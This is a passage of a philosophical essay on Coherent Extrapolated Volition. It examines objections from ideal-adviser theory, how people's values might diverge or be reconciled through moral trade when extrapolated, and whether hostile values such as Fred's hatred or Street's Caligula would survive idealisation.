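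The philosopher David Sobel raised a similar problem a year earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). Murphy (1999) quotes his central claim, that the limitations that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Muehlhauser and Williamson summarise two premises Sobel relies on, that people can judge some lives only by living them and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. The most plausible remedy is amnesia, where the adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end.

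Sobel argues that this remedy fails. A nun's life may feel quite different to someone who remembers it alongside the lives of a soldier and a gambler, so the adviser may be unable to judge what it was worth to the nun. Remembering so many lives might also drive the adviser mad. Muehlhauser and Williamson consider the reply that the adviser should be sane by definition, but a mind that could stay sane through the process might be too unlike the original person to set a standard for her.

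Sobel has two other objections that do not depend on amnesia. A person's outlook changes over time, so she has many ideal advisers, one for each moment, and they may disagree. Choosing one looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to weigh them against each other. He also fears that an adviser used to perfection would conclude that the ordinary person was better off dead, much as someone might judge their life after severe brain damage by comparing it with what they had lost.

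### Replies to Sobel

Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that ideal-adviser theorists want to define what is good for a person, and therefore need a plausible answer in every case. CEV only has to help an AI identify people's values accurately enough to produce a good result, so it could still work even if there are some lives that nobody can compare.

Muehlhauser and Williamson also suggest a way to do without amnesia, based on Bostrom's idea of a parliament. The AI simulates many versions of the same person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and some of them vote and trade with one another. No version has to live every life, and versions of different ages can vote on their disagreements. But no member of this parliament can compare its life with all the others. If most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, choosing members at random could also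 lead to "a vote by the mad". A commenter asks why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when people do not accept one as the final answer to conflicts between persons. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the fear about death still applies.

Yudkowsky gives another answer in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He denies that the right judgment of a life is always the one you would make after living it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, and he does not want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. The AI should instead model how he would judge possible experiences by his current values, including how much weight those values give to satisfying desires he does not yet have. This AI would not need to live the lives or forget them.

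He traces the objection about death to loss aversion. A loss typically hurts people about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases them, so a perfect adviser who imagines becoming ordinary again sees an enormous loss. But people who judge this way contradict themselves, and the AI would have to remove the contradictions anyway. It would then compare outcomes directly and know that the original person would experience improvements as joyful gains. Another commenter adds that an adviser with such a wonderful life would want to raise the ordinary person to its own level.

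The heroin reply is convincing, but it is hard to combine with another of Yudkowsky's aims. In 2004 he wanted extrapolation to reach far enough to reveal practices that seem harmless now but that people will later see as crimes. His possible examples include sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages. If the AI judges every future self by the person's present values, a later self's horror at such practices counts only as much as those values allow. If the AI lets later selves judge, it needs some other reason to ignore the addict. Perhaps the best reason is that people wish to become wiser and do not wish to become addicts, but this again uses the present person's wishes to determine which future selves count.

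### A self the size of a galaxy

Carlsmith thinks a person with full information would be far stranger than most philosophers imagine. He pictures "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirror-like machines. He cannot explain its appeal to the present Joe, except to say that it is "kind of like happiness", though probably not conscious. The present Joe would rather create a world of puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake.

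By hypothesis, Joe would agree if he went through the same process, but the altruist would also agree with the egoist novel if she read it. Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding to put down a dog should consult a vastly more intelligent version of the dog. Most people would doubt that such a being had much authority over what the dog values, and Carlsmith wonders what makes humans different.

Carlsmith's argument against relying on an ideal self starts from the view that things are valuable for a person because their ideal self would want them. If so, no separate truth about value could show that one way of idealising the person is more accurate than another, yet someone still has to choose one. Giving the person full information looks neutral, but it does not settle conflicts between their values, and making them more empathetic or calm assumes that these traits are good. The person's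 present wishes could decide, but those may also conflict, and relying on them would leave no way to correct them. Letting the idealised person's wishes decide is circular, because those wishes depend on the procedure being chosen. Carlsmith concludes that people have to choose how much authority to give their hypothetical selves, and that they partly create their values by living.

The best reply is that the choice of procedure might matter less than it seems, because many procedures could lead to similar values. Even if they didn't, a vague concept can still be useful. Some people are bald, although nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald. Carlsmith takes this reply seriously, and doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to maximise helium or eat as many bricks as possible. CEV could act on the values that most of a person's possible selves share and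 leave the rest open. That would be enough for the emergency first aid Yudkowsky hoped for, but probably not for deciding what a whole civilisation should become.

### Growth and replacement

Yudkowsky's far-future cheesecake lovers are nearly as strange as galaxy Joe. He leaves open whether they would still be us, but limits their power. Even if there were an 80% probability that we would come to share their passion, they would get only a veto over destroying cheesecakes. This veto seems minor because few people want to destroy cheesecakes without eating them. If the distant selves objected to prayer or marriage, a veto could deprive present people of something they value highly.

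In another example, Yudkowsky imagines the America of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended. Others might be horrified that federal law had forced every state to accept that black people were people, which they saw as the opinion of a few whites. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He concludes that something in the distant future is certain to horrify us too, because things will get better.

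The example shows that people's horror at a change is poor evidence that the change is bad, but it doesn't show that the change is good, because people in 2000 judge it by the values it gave them. The example also compares different people. Values could change between generations because children grew up with new ones, even if their grandparents kept the old ones. An AI that extrapolated a slaveholder of 1800 would have to work out whether that man would repudiate slavery if he knew more and thought longer, and the history of later generations cannot settle that.

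The monk's case raises the problem within one life. He and his extrapolated self could agree about every fact of both lives and still disagree about which is better, because each judges by his own values. The extrapolated self is glad to be free after forty years of praying to nobody, and he sees his lack of regret as a sign of progress. The present monk thinks he would be losing the centre of his life, and that not missing it would make the loss worse.

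Some of the present monk's dread may come from the quirk Yudkowsky describes. If he had to trade something worth 10 to him for something worth 15, the loss could feel like 20 to 25, making the trade seem bad. With the quirk corrected, he would see a gain of 5. But the correction helps only if he already sees some value in what he would get. If a life without God is worth nothing to him, he still loses 10.

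The way a person's values change can help show whether they have grown or been replaced. Carlsmith discusses the idea that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, as when an orator could convince you of anything. By this test, people's love for their home towns would be suspect, because they would have loved other towns had they grown up there, yet few of them consider that love a fraud. A manipulative message could also pass the test, since it might work only because of its content.

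A better sign of growth is that the change satisfies something the person already wants. Fred hopes to outgrow hatred, and Harriet is ashamed of her spite, so both can recognise the later self as an improvement. Giovanni's case is less clear, because he may want his opinions to be consistent without wanting to give up any particular one. The monk doesn't want to lose God, but he may want to believe only what is true, and he may never have had to decide which matters more to him. He could see the change as growth, though a painful one, if he cares more about truth, but it looks more like replacement if his faith comes first.

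Carlsmith would let the monk decide how far to trust his extrapolated self, but CEV gives him less choice. Yudkowsky does give some weight to a person's immediate decisions, and the later monk's requests would count for less the more distant he is from the present one. Yudkowsky also intends the AI to replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated selves do not want it to act on their extrapolated volitions. But the extrapolated monk would have to be the one to refuse, and he no longer minds what he has lost.

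## Why small moral differences could grow under extrapolation

The AI would count the new values of both the monk and his neighbours in deciding what to do for everyone. Even if they all get on well today and none of them wishes anyone harm, they might come to want futures that cannot exist together.

### Everyday conduct and complete power

*CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a post on LessWrong, observes that people's ideologies reveal little about how they treat those around them. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, an extreme libertarian and a total utilitarian (someone who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing) may each be rude, polite, arrogant or compassionate. Ideology matters more when they vote, give to charity or gain some power. It would be surprising, for example, if a Marxist donated to a Conservative party. If each had complete power over the universe, ideology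 would predict most of what they did and personality very little. The post predicts that in almost every case one person's paradise would be "literal hell" for the others, and quite possibly for the person who imagined it.

The post explains this by distinguishing "near mode", in which people think about concrete situations close to them, from "far mode", in which they think about distant or abstract ones. Other people and practical limits temper what someone wants in near mode, but they don't temper a person's vision of the ideal universe. The author thinks the clause about being more the people we wished we were draws mainly on these untested ideals. The AI would then find less agreement the more it extrapolates, and having people grow up together in the model would only hide the difficulty.

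The post gives no evidence for the claim about hell, and the claim is probably too strong. A libertarian might find a Marxist's ideal world dreary and unfair without suffering much in it. But it is easy to believe the weaker claim that people agree more about daily life than about the ideal universe.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, argues that present agreement may not last, partly because many of the things people agree on, such as health and wealth, are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want diseases cured. Once technology has cured those diseases, the first may want people to live in uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the second would consider close to worthless.

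People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government put it under heavy pressure, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice. If people conformed only because they feared such pressure, extrapolation could undo their agreement, since nobody can punish a wish inside a model. But most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and an AI that modelled their minds would find that disapproval, whatever first caused it.

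### Two people and two goods

A small invented example shows how extra power can reveal a disagreement. Let x and y be two good things, perhaps wilderness and cities. A gives each unit of x a value of 0.9 and each unit of y a value of 0.1, and B does the reverse:

A's value = 0.9x + 0.1y

B's value = 0.1x + 0.9y

At first, nobody can make more than 10 units of either good. A and B both want 10 of each, so an observer would think they had the same values. Then technology removes these limits, and they have enough resources to make 1,000 units in any mixture.

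| Resources and who decides | x | y | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 of each, either decides | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 units, A decides | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| 1,000 units, B decides | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| 1,000 units, split evenly | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

A and B used to agree because getting more x never meant giving up y. Their values have not changed, and neither dislikes what the other wants.

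The weights in this example differ a lot. If A's weights were 0.51 and 0.49 and B's were the reverse, A would still make only x, since each unit of x is worth slightly more to A. B would then get 490 of a possible 510, or 96%. So even a slight difference can make two people choose opposite worlds, but in this model each would be nearly as happy with the other's choice. Small differences would do serious damage only if a world slightly different from someone's ideal were also worth much less to them.

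### How alien another person's ideal could be

Yudkowsky believes that human values are fragile, meaning that an otherwise good future could be worthless if it lacked a single ingredient. For instance, if nobody ever felt bored, everyone might repeat one perfect experience forever. He uses this idea to explain why an AI with almost the right goals might still produce a worthless future. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), asks why the same reasoning would not apply to other humans. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with pleasant experiences inside a machine that cut them off from reality. If they still felt that way after reflection, they would be like paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

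The general argument is that two sets of values may give similar rankings of ordinary options but differ on which option is best out of everything physically possible. The same statistical pattern appears in physical strength, where people with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms seldom has the strongest grip. A superintelligence would search a far larger range of options than people do today, and could find a world that is perfect by one person's values but contains nothing of value by another's.

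Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the same track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger traveling between those stations can take any of them. Beyond West Oakland, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. In Alexander's example, a utilitarian and a religious believer both give to charity and refuse to steal from the poor. With unlimited power, the utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer would have everyone sing to God inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. These are caricatures that most utilitarians and believers would reject, but they show how two people can agree on every familiar question for different reasons.

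Even people who share a moral theory could diverge. Classical utilitarians count both happiness and suffering, while negative utilitarians care chiefly about preventing suffering. Carlsmith notes that the two groups read the same blogs and argue in the same style, yet with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would seek endless bliss and the negative utilitarians an empty universe. Two classical utilitarians might also disagree about which experience is the most pleasant. Forethought calls such choices "free parameters": which experiences are best, what sort of brain produces them most efficiently, and how to trade one good against another. If no moral facts exist independently of what people think, Forethought sees little reason to expect that different people would settle all of these the same way on reflection.

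In the two-goods example, suppose A and B both care only about x, but each wants it made to a different exact recipe. If A decides, A gets 1,000 and B gets nothing, even though a one-sentence description of their values would be the same for both.

Reflection might also widen differences over time. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. People who set out from the same spot and walk 10 metres stay near one another whichever way they go, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. If their directions differ by one degree, for example, they are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 2.8 kilometres apart after 100 miles. Forethought's diagram shows reflection as a partly random walk, in which people keep changing direction. Forethought calculates that if the walk is completely random, the expected distance between two people grows with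 the square root of time. A hundred times as much reflection would then put them only ten times as far apart. In a comment on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse's (2025) summary of Forethought's essay, a reader called OscarD distrusts the exact numbers because the model places moral views on a two-dimensional surface for no stated reason, but thinks the general effect is right.

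Neither kind of walk includes anything that draws people together, so the divergence they illustrate is an assumption. A good enough argument might persuade people from many starting points, as proofs do in mathematics. Carlsmith fairly calls the idea that humans would converge on reflection a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended, but nobody has shown that they would diverge either.

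Carlsmith has doubts about where the argument leads. Someone who accepted it completely would also have to distrust their future self, because a book or a love affair might slightly change their values. He thinks many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser, and he is wary of judging anyone by what they would do as its dictator. One of his readers adds that if everyone with different values made the world worse for us, we should regret ordinary population growth. Yet few people would prefer an Earth with 800 million inhabitants to one with 8 billion just to have a larger share of the power. This comparison is reassuring about people who must live alongside one another, but less so about what one of them would do alone with complete power.

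### Agreement first or extrapolation first

If extrapolation drives people apart, the AI could look for agreement before it extrapolates. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* proposes constructing the coherent volition of humanity as it is now, and only then extrapolating it. The AI would start from what people share in daily life and at first leave out anyone's private vision of the universe.

It is hard to say what the AI would extrapolate, because Yudkowsky's procedure works on a model of a person's mind, and a list of agreed wishes has no beliefs to correct or feelings that can change. The AI could invent a composite person, but this doesn't help A and B. If the composite's weights are the average of theirs, 0.5 for each good, then all x, all y and every mixture in between are worth 500 to it. The composite would object to waste but have no preference between x and y, which is all that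 A and B disagree about.

People who agree now may also share the same mistakes. Extrapolation might correct these later, but by then the calculation would have excluded anyone who disagreed, and who might have been right. Another reader of the post suggests acting only on wishes that a group has now and would still have after extrapolation. This protects people from conclusions they would now reject, but it would also preserve any error they are not yet willing to give up.

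Replying in the comments, Yudkowsky would keep the original order but change the question the AI asks its model. He wants the AI to model what a Christian fundamentalist would choose if he expected each action to have the results the AI expects, rather than tell him that God doesn't exist and then model him screaming that the AI is wrong. Yudkowsky writes that this would "mostly eliminate far mode", except where far mode applied to "particular, concrete, lived-in scenarios".

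On this approach, the AI would have A anticipate life in a world with 1,000 units of wilderness and no cities, rather than ask A whether x matters more than y. A might miss restaurants and company, and discover that the last few hundred units of wilderness added almost nothing. The post tentatively suggests that many ideologues would find their own paradise unpleasant in the same way.

The reply helps less with parts of the universe where A will never live. A would still be thinking in far mode about whether distant galaxies should contain wilderness, cities or nothing, however vividly the AI described them. The reply also conflicts with the wish to be better when a person's deepest wish is ideological. Gregg, who longs to stop compromising with heretics, would say that his everyday friendliness is a weakness and his doctrine is his real self. When someone asked whether this had always been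 the plan, Yudkowsky said he had not explicitly formulated the issue in 2004. He was still unsure how to balance what people say they want against their urges.

### Trade in place of agreement

A and B may not need to agree. An even split gives each of them 500, compared with the 100 each would get if the other decided everything. Forethought considers this kind of compromise the most likely route to a very good future, because it doubts that most people will converge on the same values.

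Moral trade is an exchange that people make because each thinks it improves the world. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about preventing litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, people with ordinary ideas of a good life could have the Milky Way, while total utilitarians take all the other galaxies they can reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they want. Forethought adds that superintelligent AI could find many more such deals and make contracts that nobody can break.

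The split between A and B is less impressive than these examples because it doesn't increase the total. However they divide the 1,000 units, the two values add up to 1,000, so any change that helps one hurts the other by the same amount. Tossing a coin for all 1,000 units would also give each of them 500 on average, so the split only removes the risk of getting nothing.

Trade creates value when people's wants fit together. For example, a "hybrid good" serves two sets of values at once. People who want bliss and people who want wisdom might found a society whose members are both blissful and wise. For A and B, the hybrid good could be a garden city. If each unit of it counts as 0.8 of a unit of x and 0.8 of a unit of y, 1,000 units are worth 800 to each of them. The garden city is better than the split as long as it captures more than half of each good.

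Diminishing returns also help. Suppose the value of each good grows with the square root of its amount, so four times as much is only twice as good. If A decides, A makes about 988 units of x and 12 of y, worth 28.6 to A. An even split is worth 22.4 to A, or 78% of that, compared with 56% in the original model.

One reader of the LessWrong post thinks CEV would reach agreement through this sort of compromise, and that extrapolation would help because people have tended to cooperate more over time. Another replies that CEV is an algorithm, so it will not continue that trend unless someone designs it to. The designers would have to choose whether to count what each extrapolated person wants or what those people would accept after bargaining. The second option would build in the compromise that Yudkowsky wanted people to be free to abandon.

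Persuasion could also help small moral differences grow. OscarD suggests that if a few people sincerely look for what is right, the rest may absorb their views over generations. Moorhouse worries that worse ideas may spread more easily, even among people who reason very well.

### When trade fails

Forethought calls a preference linear in resources if twice the resources are always twice as good. Trade brings little when both sides have such preferences. A and B both have them in the original model, and without a hybrid good they have nothing to gain from trading with each other.

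Wealth would not necessarily lead people to spend more on others, even once they had met their own needs. Forethought agrees that most resources would eventually go to whichever wants are slowest to run out, but these need not be altruistic. Someone might want to collect galaxies or build ever more shrines to themselves. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that income. This is only weak evidence about extrapolated people, since billionaires' habits may reflect concern for status and inattention that further thought would change.

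Having similar values can make it harder for people to bargain. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Claudia can make a good bargain with either of them. Annie and Bob have a harder time bargaining with each other because they both want the same resources for worship, and no act of worship serves both gods.

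Dividing the universe also fails if people care about what happens in one another's share. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who fill their garages and backyards with paperclips. A liberal neighbour would leave them alone, but one who wants the whole world to be as happy or beautiful as possible has what Carlsmith calls "meddling preferences" and will mind that the backyards are going to waste. A has meddling preferences too. Of the 500 that A gets from the even split, 450 comes from A's own half and only 50 from B's. A would have everything A wanted if A judged only the half A controls.

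Forethought also discusses threats, which don't require malice. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over his resources. If anyone carries out such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good that trade achieves. Bargaining is harder still with people who want others harmed.

The outcome also depends on who holds power. If B controlled only 10 of the 1,000 units, the result would be 990 x and 10 y, worth 108 to B, only slightly more than if A had decided everything. Under majority rule, people might ban something that most of them value little and a few value enormously. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which from a hedonist's perspective may be among the best things money can buy. CEV could have a similar effect, because Yudkowsky wanted coherence to be easier to block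 than to create.

The timing of a bargain also matters, which gives some support to seeking agreement before extrapolation. Forethought notes that people who bargain now may be satisfied with goods they soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, they may have only linear wants left, which are much harder to satisfy. A deal between the present A and B would be easier to reach than one between their extrapolated selves, although both might later regret its terms.

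In a *Better Futures Discussion Thread* from April 2026, Moorhouse describes people who could still get what they want. Some only need their own part of the world to suit them, as long as nothing repugnant happens elsewhere. Others want things that require very little sacrifice from everyone else. He thinks these positions are weaker than they first appear, but not hopeless. He also warns against calling a future barren because it achieves only a tiny fraction of the best possible value, since it might still be far better than the world today.

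Another participant in the thread questions the search for a best future. Forethought compares that search to sailing towards a small island, but this participant would rather improve the ship so that society keeps drifting into better waters, even if it never reaches the island. This fits the emergency first aid that Yudkowsky hoped for, because people can agree to fix an urgent problem without agreeing on a long-term goal. But they would eventually disagree about what counts as better. Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with those who would welcome radically different successors. Both groups want to avoid an obvious AI catastrophe, but they might disagree profoundly about what should come next.

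### Living together without a common goal

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the view that a society has a deep objective that everyone's better self would endorse, and that every disagreement is a misunderstanding. They cite Yudkowsky's 2004 essay when describing this view. They think societies contain real conflicts of aims that no argument will remove, and that people live together through norms, laws and other ways of settling disputes. They suspect that trying to align everyone could do more harm than good, because one group may end up imposing its values on the others.

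The criticism only partly applies to CEV, because Yudkowsky did not assume that people would agree about everything, and he wanted the AI to stay out of matters they disagree on.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, also prefer to leave disagreement in place. They want AI systems to help people flourish, with individuals and communities deciding for themselves what that means, and they want many legitimate centres of oversight instead of a single "moral chokepoint". They write mainly about current chatbots and agents. A commenter on the LessWrong post proposes a bolder version, in which a superintelligence would carry out a separate CEV for each community. Someone objected in reply that this would permanently fix the division into communities, even if people later learned something that made them "flee in horror from it".

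People with different aims have shared countries, at least while they needed one another. Carlsmith observes that people also rely on checks and balances so that they never have to find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power. Even a superintelligence that treated everyone fairly could upset that balance by giving people far more to divide. An AI that acted only where A and B agree would make the first 10 units of each good, then leave them to settle what to do with the other 980.

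## Whether hostile values would survive extrapolation

A and B wanted different worlds, but neither wished the other any harm. Some people do want others to suffer, serve them or be deprived. Such a desire is a hostile value, whether the person wants the harm for its own sake or as a means to something else. If extrapolation got rid of hostile values, amplifying people's wishes would be much less dangerous.

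Whether a hostile value would survive extrapolation depends on what sustains it. Mistaken hostility rests on a false belief. Disowned hostility comes from a source that the person would reject if they saw it. Endorsed hostility is a desire for harm for its own sake, which the person recognises and wants to keep.

### Mistaken hostility

A farmer wants his neighbour driven out of the village because he believes her witchcraft killed his cattle, which in fact died of anthrax. Once the AI adds this fact to its model of him, the modelled farmer has no reason to want her gone. The change is at a short distance if he would accept the explanation from a vet, and at a longer distance if he would first have to stop believing in witches.

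This works only if the belief produced the hostility. The farmer may have wanted her field for years and believed the accusation because it suited him. The AI could test this by correcting the belief in its model of him and watching what he does next. If he apologises, the belief caused his hostility, but if he accuses her of poisoning the well a week later, the witchcraft accusation was only an excuse.

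Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to bring people closer together, partly because many disagreements come from wrong guesses about facts or poor solutions to problems. Some readers on LessWrong went further and argued that if the modelled people all had the same knowledge and reasoned perfectly, they would agree about every fact and differ only in their basic goals. But an extrapolated human may still reason like a human and keep a few errors.

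Goodwill can also rest on a mistake. A woman may be fond of an old friend only because she doesn't know he informed on her father to the secret police. An AI that modeled her as knowing the truth might conclude that she would want revenge. Suppose that 30 people in 100 want some group punished and the other 70 do not. If 20 of the 30 are hostile because of false beliefs, and 7 of the 70 are tolerant because of false beliefs, correcting everyone's beliefs leaves 17 hostile people. If 20 of the 70 were tolerant for that reason, the number of hostile people would stay at 30.

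Extrapolation would probably weaken hostility more than goodwill, because it would correct false beliefs, and people seldom need false beliefs to leave strangers alone. This is less certain where one group has wronged another and hidden it, since learning the truth could make the wronged group more hostile.

### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky's example of disowned hostility is Fred, who wants to kill Steve. Fred claims to be protecting other people, but he is acting on a hatred that he hopes to outgrow. In a simpler version, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky would not consider murdering Steve on Fred's behalf a way of helping Fred.

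In Yudkowsky's example, Fred imagines growing into a "celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. His wish to stop hating grows stronger even after he gives up the myth that such beings exist. If the wish had depended on the myth, it might have disappeared once he knew more.

An AI would need some way to tell a rationalisation from a real reason. It could change Fred's hatred and Steve's conduct separately and see which one Fred's wish to kill Steve depends on. This table compares Yudkowsky's Fred with an honest Fred, who means what he says about protecting people.

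| Situation in the model | Yudkowsky's Fred | Honest Fred |
|---|---|---|
| Steve hurts people and Fred hates him | Wants to kill | Wants to kill |
| Steve hurts people and Fred does not hate him | Does not | Wants to kill |
| Steve hurts nobody and Fred hates him | Wants to kill | Does not |
| Steve hurts nobody and Fred does not hate him | Does not | Does not |

If Steve is harmless, the honest Fred's hostility is mistaken, and learning the facts will end it. If Steve is dangerous, more knowledge might lead the honest Fred to call the police instead of killing Steve, but removing hatred would make no difference. Many real people would fall between the two Freds. A man might want to kill only someone he both hated and thought dangerous, so losing either the hatred or the belief would stop him.

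Now suppose Fred is proud of his hatred and thinks only a coward forgives an enemy. If the AI asks whether he wants this desire counted, he says yes, so his wish to be better no longer protects Steve.

Yudkowsky points out that if the programmers told the AI to extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred, they would be using their own judgment that compassion is good and hatred bad. He wants the AI to extrapolate people's ability to make such judgments, so that it doesn't have to rely on the programmers' conclusions. By the same reasoning, the AI cannot remove the proud Fred's hatred just because it is hatred.

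Steve might still be safe. Fred's pride could rest on a false belief, for instance that his dead father would have wanted revenge. He might grow tired of hating after fifty more years, or come to like Steve as they grow up together in the model. He might be proud of hating Steve and still think murder wrong. These outcomes depend on what Fred is like, and the definition of CEV doesn't guarantee any of them.

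One participant in a LessWrong discussion took the pessimistic view that extrapolating a serial killer would produce an extremely good serial killer, not Gandhi. Another replied that a killer who fully understood his own condition might want something quite different, but admitted that he did not know what. Neither could settle the matter, because Yudkowsky never specified the procedure. Some ways of specifying it would probably remove a wish to kill outsiders, and others would not.

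A sceptic in a related discussion thought this undermined the argument for CEV. People had turned to CEV because a written list of moral principles could go horribly wrong, but that is no reason to prefer it if consulting human minds can go just as wrong. Yudkowsky would answer that CEV can correct itself and a fixed list cannot. That helps when the programmers have made a mistake. It helps less when the problem is what people want, because the same people would decide on the correction.

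### Whether reason alone would end endorsed hostility

The philosopher Michael Smith gave grounds for optimism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it. That version would have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly, which includes making your desires more coherent. Smith thought that people who argue about reasons assume that the answer holds for anyone in the same circumstances. If there are reasons of this kind, fully rational people must end up wanting the same things.

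Smith accepted that nobody had yet shown that fully rational people would agree in their values. He took encouragement from moral arguments that had ended in agreement, and suspected that many disagreements last because one side follows a religious authority instead of thinking freely with other people. His conditions for full rationality are close to CEV's clauses about knowing more and thinking better. If he is right, the proud Fred would keep his hatred only if everyone else in his place would also hate Steve. Fully rational people could still, in principle, agree on something dreadful, though Smith did not expect that.

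The philosopher Sharon Street rejects this picture in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She describes "ideally coherent eccentrics", who have very strange values but have made no mistake of fact or logic. One cares only about counting blades of grass. Another, borrowed from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is a Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows exactly what their suffering is like and has no desires that conflict with this aim, so there would be nothing for extrapolation to correct. Street accepts that this Caligula would have reason to torture people, while everyone else would have their own reasons to stop him.

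She makes this conclusion easier to accept by stressing how hard it is to be ideally coherent. Hardly anyone's beliefs and values are perfectly coherent, and an ideally coherent Caligula, described in full detail, would barely resemble a human being. Actual tyrants usually want to be safe, admired and perhaps loved, and they may care about a few people. Extrapolation could bring these wishes into conflict with their cruelty, and might then end either the cruelty or the affection.

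Street's title comes from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about pleasure and pain in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that very intelligent beings might be unable to hold some goals. It claims that the man would drop his indifference if he were fully rational, because he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. By the same reasoning, Caligula might see that it makes no difference whose pain it is. But this argument works only if people can discover through reason that pain is bad regardless of what a person cares about, which Street denies.

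A reply to Street, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), discusses a version in which the man's preferences change at midnight. On Tuesday, he regrets booking an agonising operation for that day. As Street points out, his earlier and later selves would be in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. An extrapolation that checks for predictable regret could help a man like this, as well as a Fred who endorses his hatred whenever he has just seen Steve but is ashamed of it by evening. It would do nothing about a Caligula who is always cruel and never regrets it.

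The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to respecting other people. On her view, even the supposedly perfectly consistent Caligula contradicts himself, and extrapolation might reveal the contradiction to him. Street replies that practical reasoning alone commits people to hardly anything, and that the content of their reasons comes from the values they happen to start with.

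Yudkowsky didn't rely on Smith or Korsgaard being right. He wrote that if some moral argument were so compelling that any open-minded human had to accept it, the extrapolation would find it. But he didn't expect this, and thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand theory to discover, which puts him closer to Street. Without such an argument, CEV's output would depend on what human beings happen to be like.

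Yudkowsky also invented a species whose extrapolated volition would be terrible. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith recalls Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, in which humans meet crystalline, insect-like aliens who eat their own sentient, suffering children. The aliens approve of this on reflection, and kept doing it after they became able to change themselves. The adults would agree strongly, with very little muddle. Including the children's volitions might not help, because an AI that extrapolated a child's wishes through fifty more years of growing up would find that the child, as an adult, approved too.

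The story shows that a society could be consistent, well informed and in full agreement about something monstrous, but it is not evidence about human beings, who have a different history. Street's Caligula shows only that one consistent, well-informed person with monstrous values is possible. How many people are anything like him matters far more for CEV, and we cannot learn that from philosophy alone.

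### Yudkowsky's other grounds for hope

Even if some hatred survived in individuals, Yudkowsky expected opposing hatreds to cancel in the combined result while goodwill added up.

But cancelling does not remove hatred from anyone's volition. Two enemies could go on hating each other after any amount of reflection, and the AI would not act for either of them.

Enemies can also agree about whom else to persecute. In 1529 the Catholic and Lutheran princes of the Holy Roman Empire were bitterly divided, but both backed a law that made it a capital crime to rebaptise adults, as the Anabaptists did. They could also have agreed on the principle that rulers should punish heresy, although each side thought the other was heretical. If the AI looked for rules that both sides supported, it would find one in favour of persecution, even though Catholic and Lutheran hatreds would cancel out if it looked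 only at who hated whom.

People who wish everyone well can still want incompatible things. A missionary who loves everyone may want to save them from false religion, by force if necessary, while a secular doctor who loves everyone may want to protect them from the missionary. They agree only on simple things, such as feeding people and treating their illnesses.

Yudkowsky has another argument for people who think the rest of humanity are "rotten bastards". He asks what they are comparing humanity with, since calling people rotten requires an idea of something better, and that idea came from a human mind. When you imagine something horrible that others might want and say "yuck", he wants the AI to extrapolate the part of you that says "yuck", and it doesn't have to act on the part that imagined the horror.

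This is a good answer to someone who despises all human beings, including themselves, because their disgust proves that at least one human has a better standard. It is a weaker answer to someone who fears certain other people. A prisoner's horror at being tortured shows that the prisoner has a decent standard, but is no evidence that the torturer has one. A person can also understand a standard without caring about it. A cruel man may know exactly what kindness would require and feel his own "yuck" toward it.

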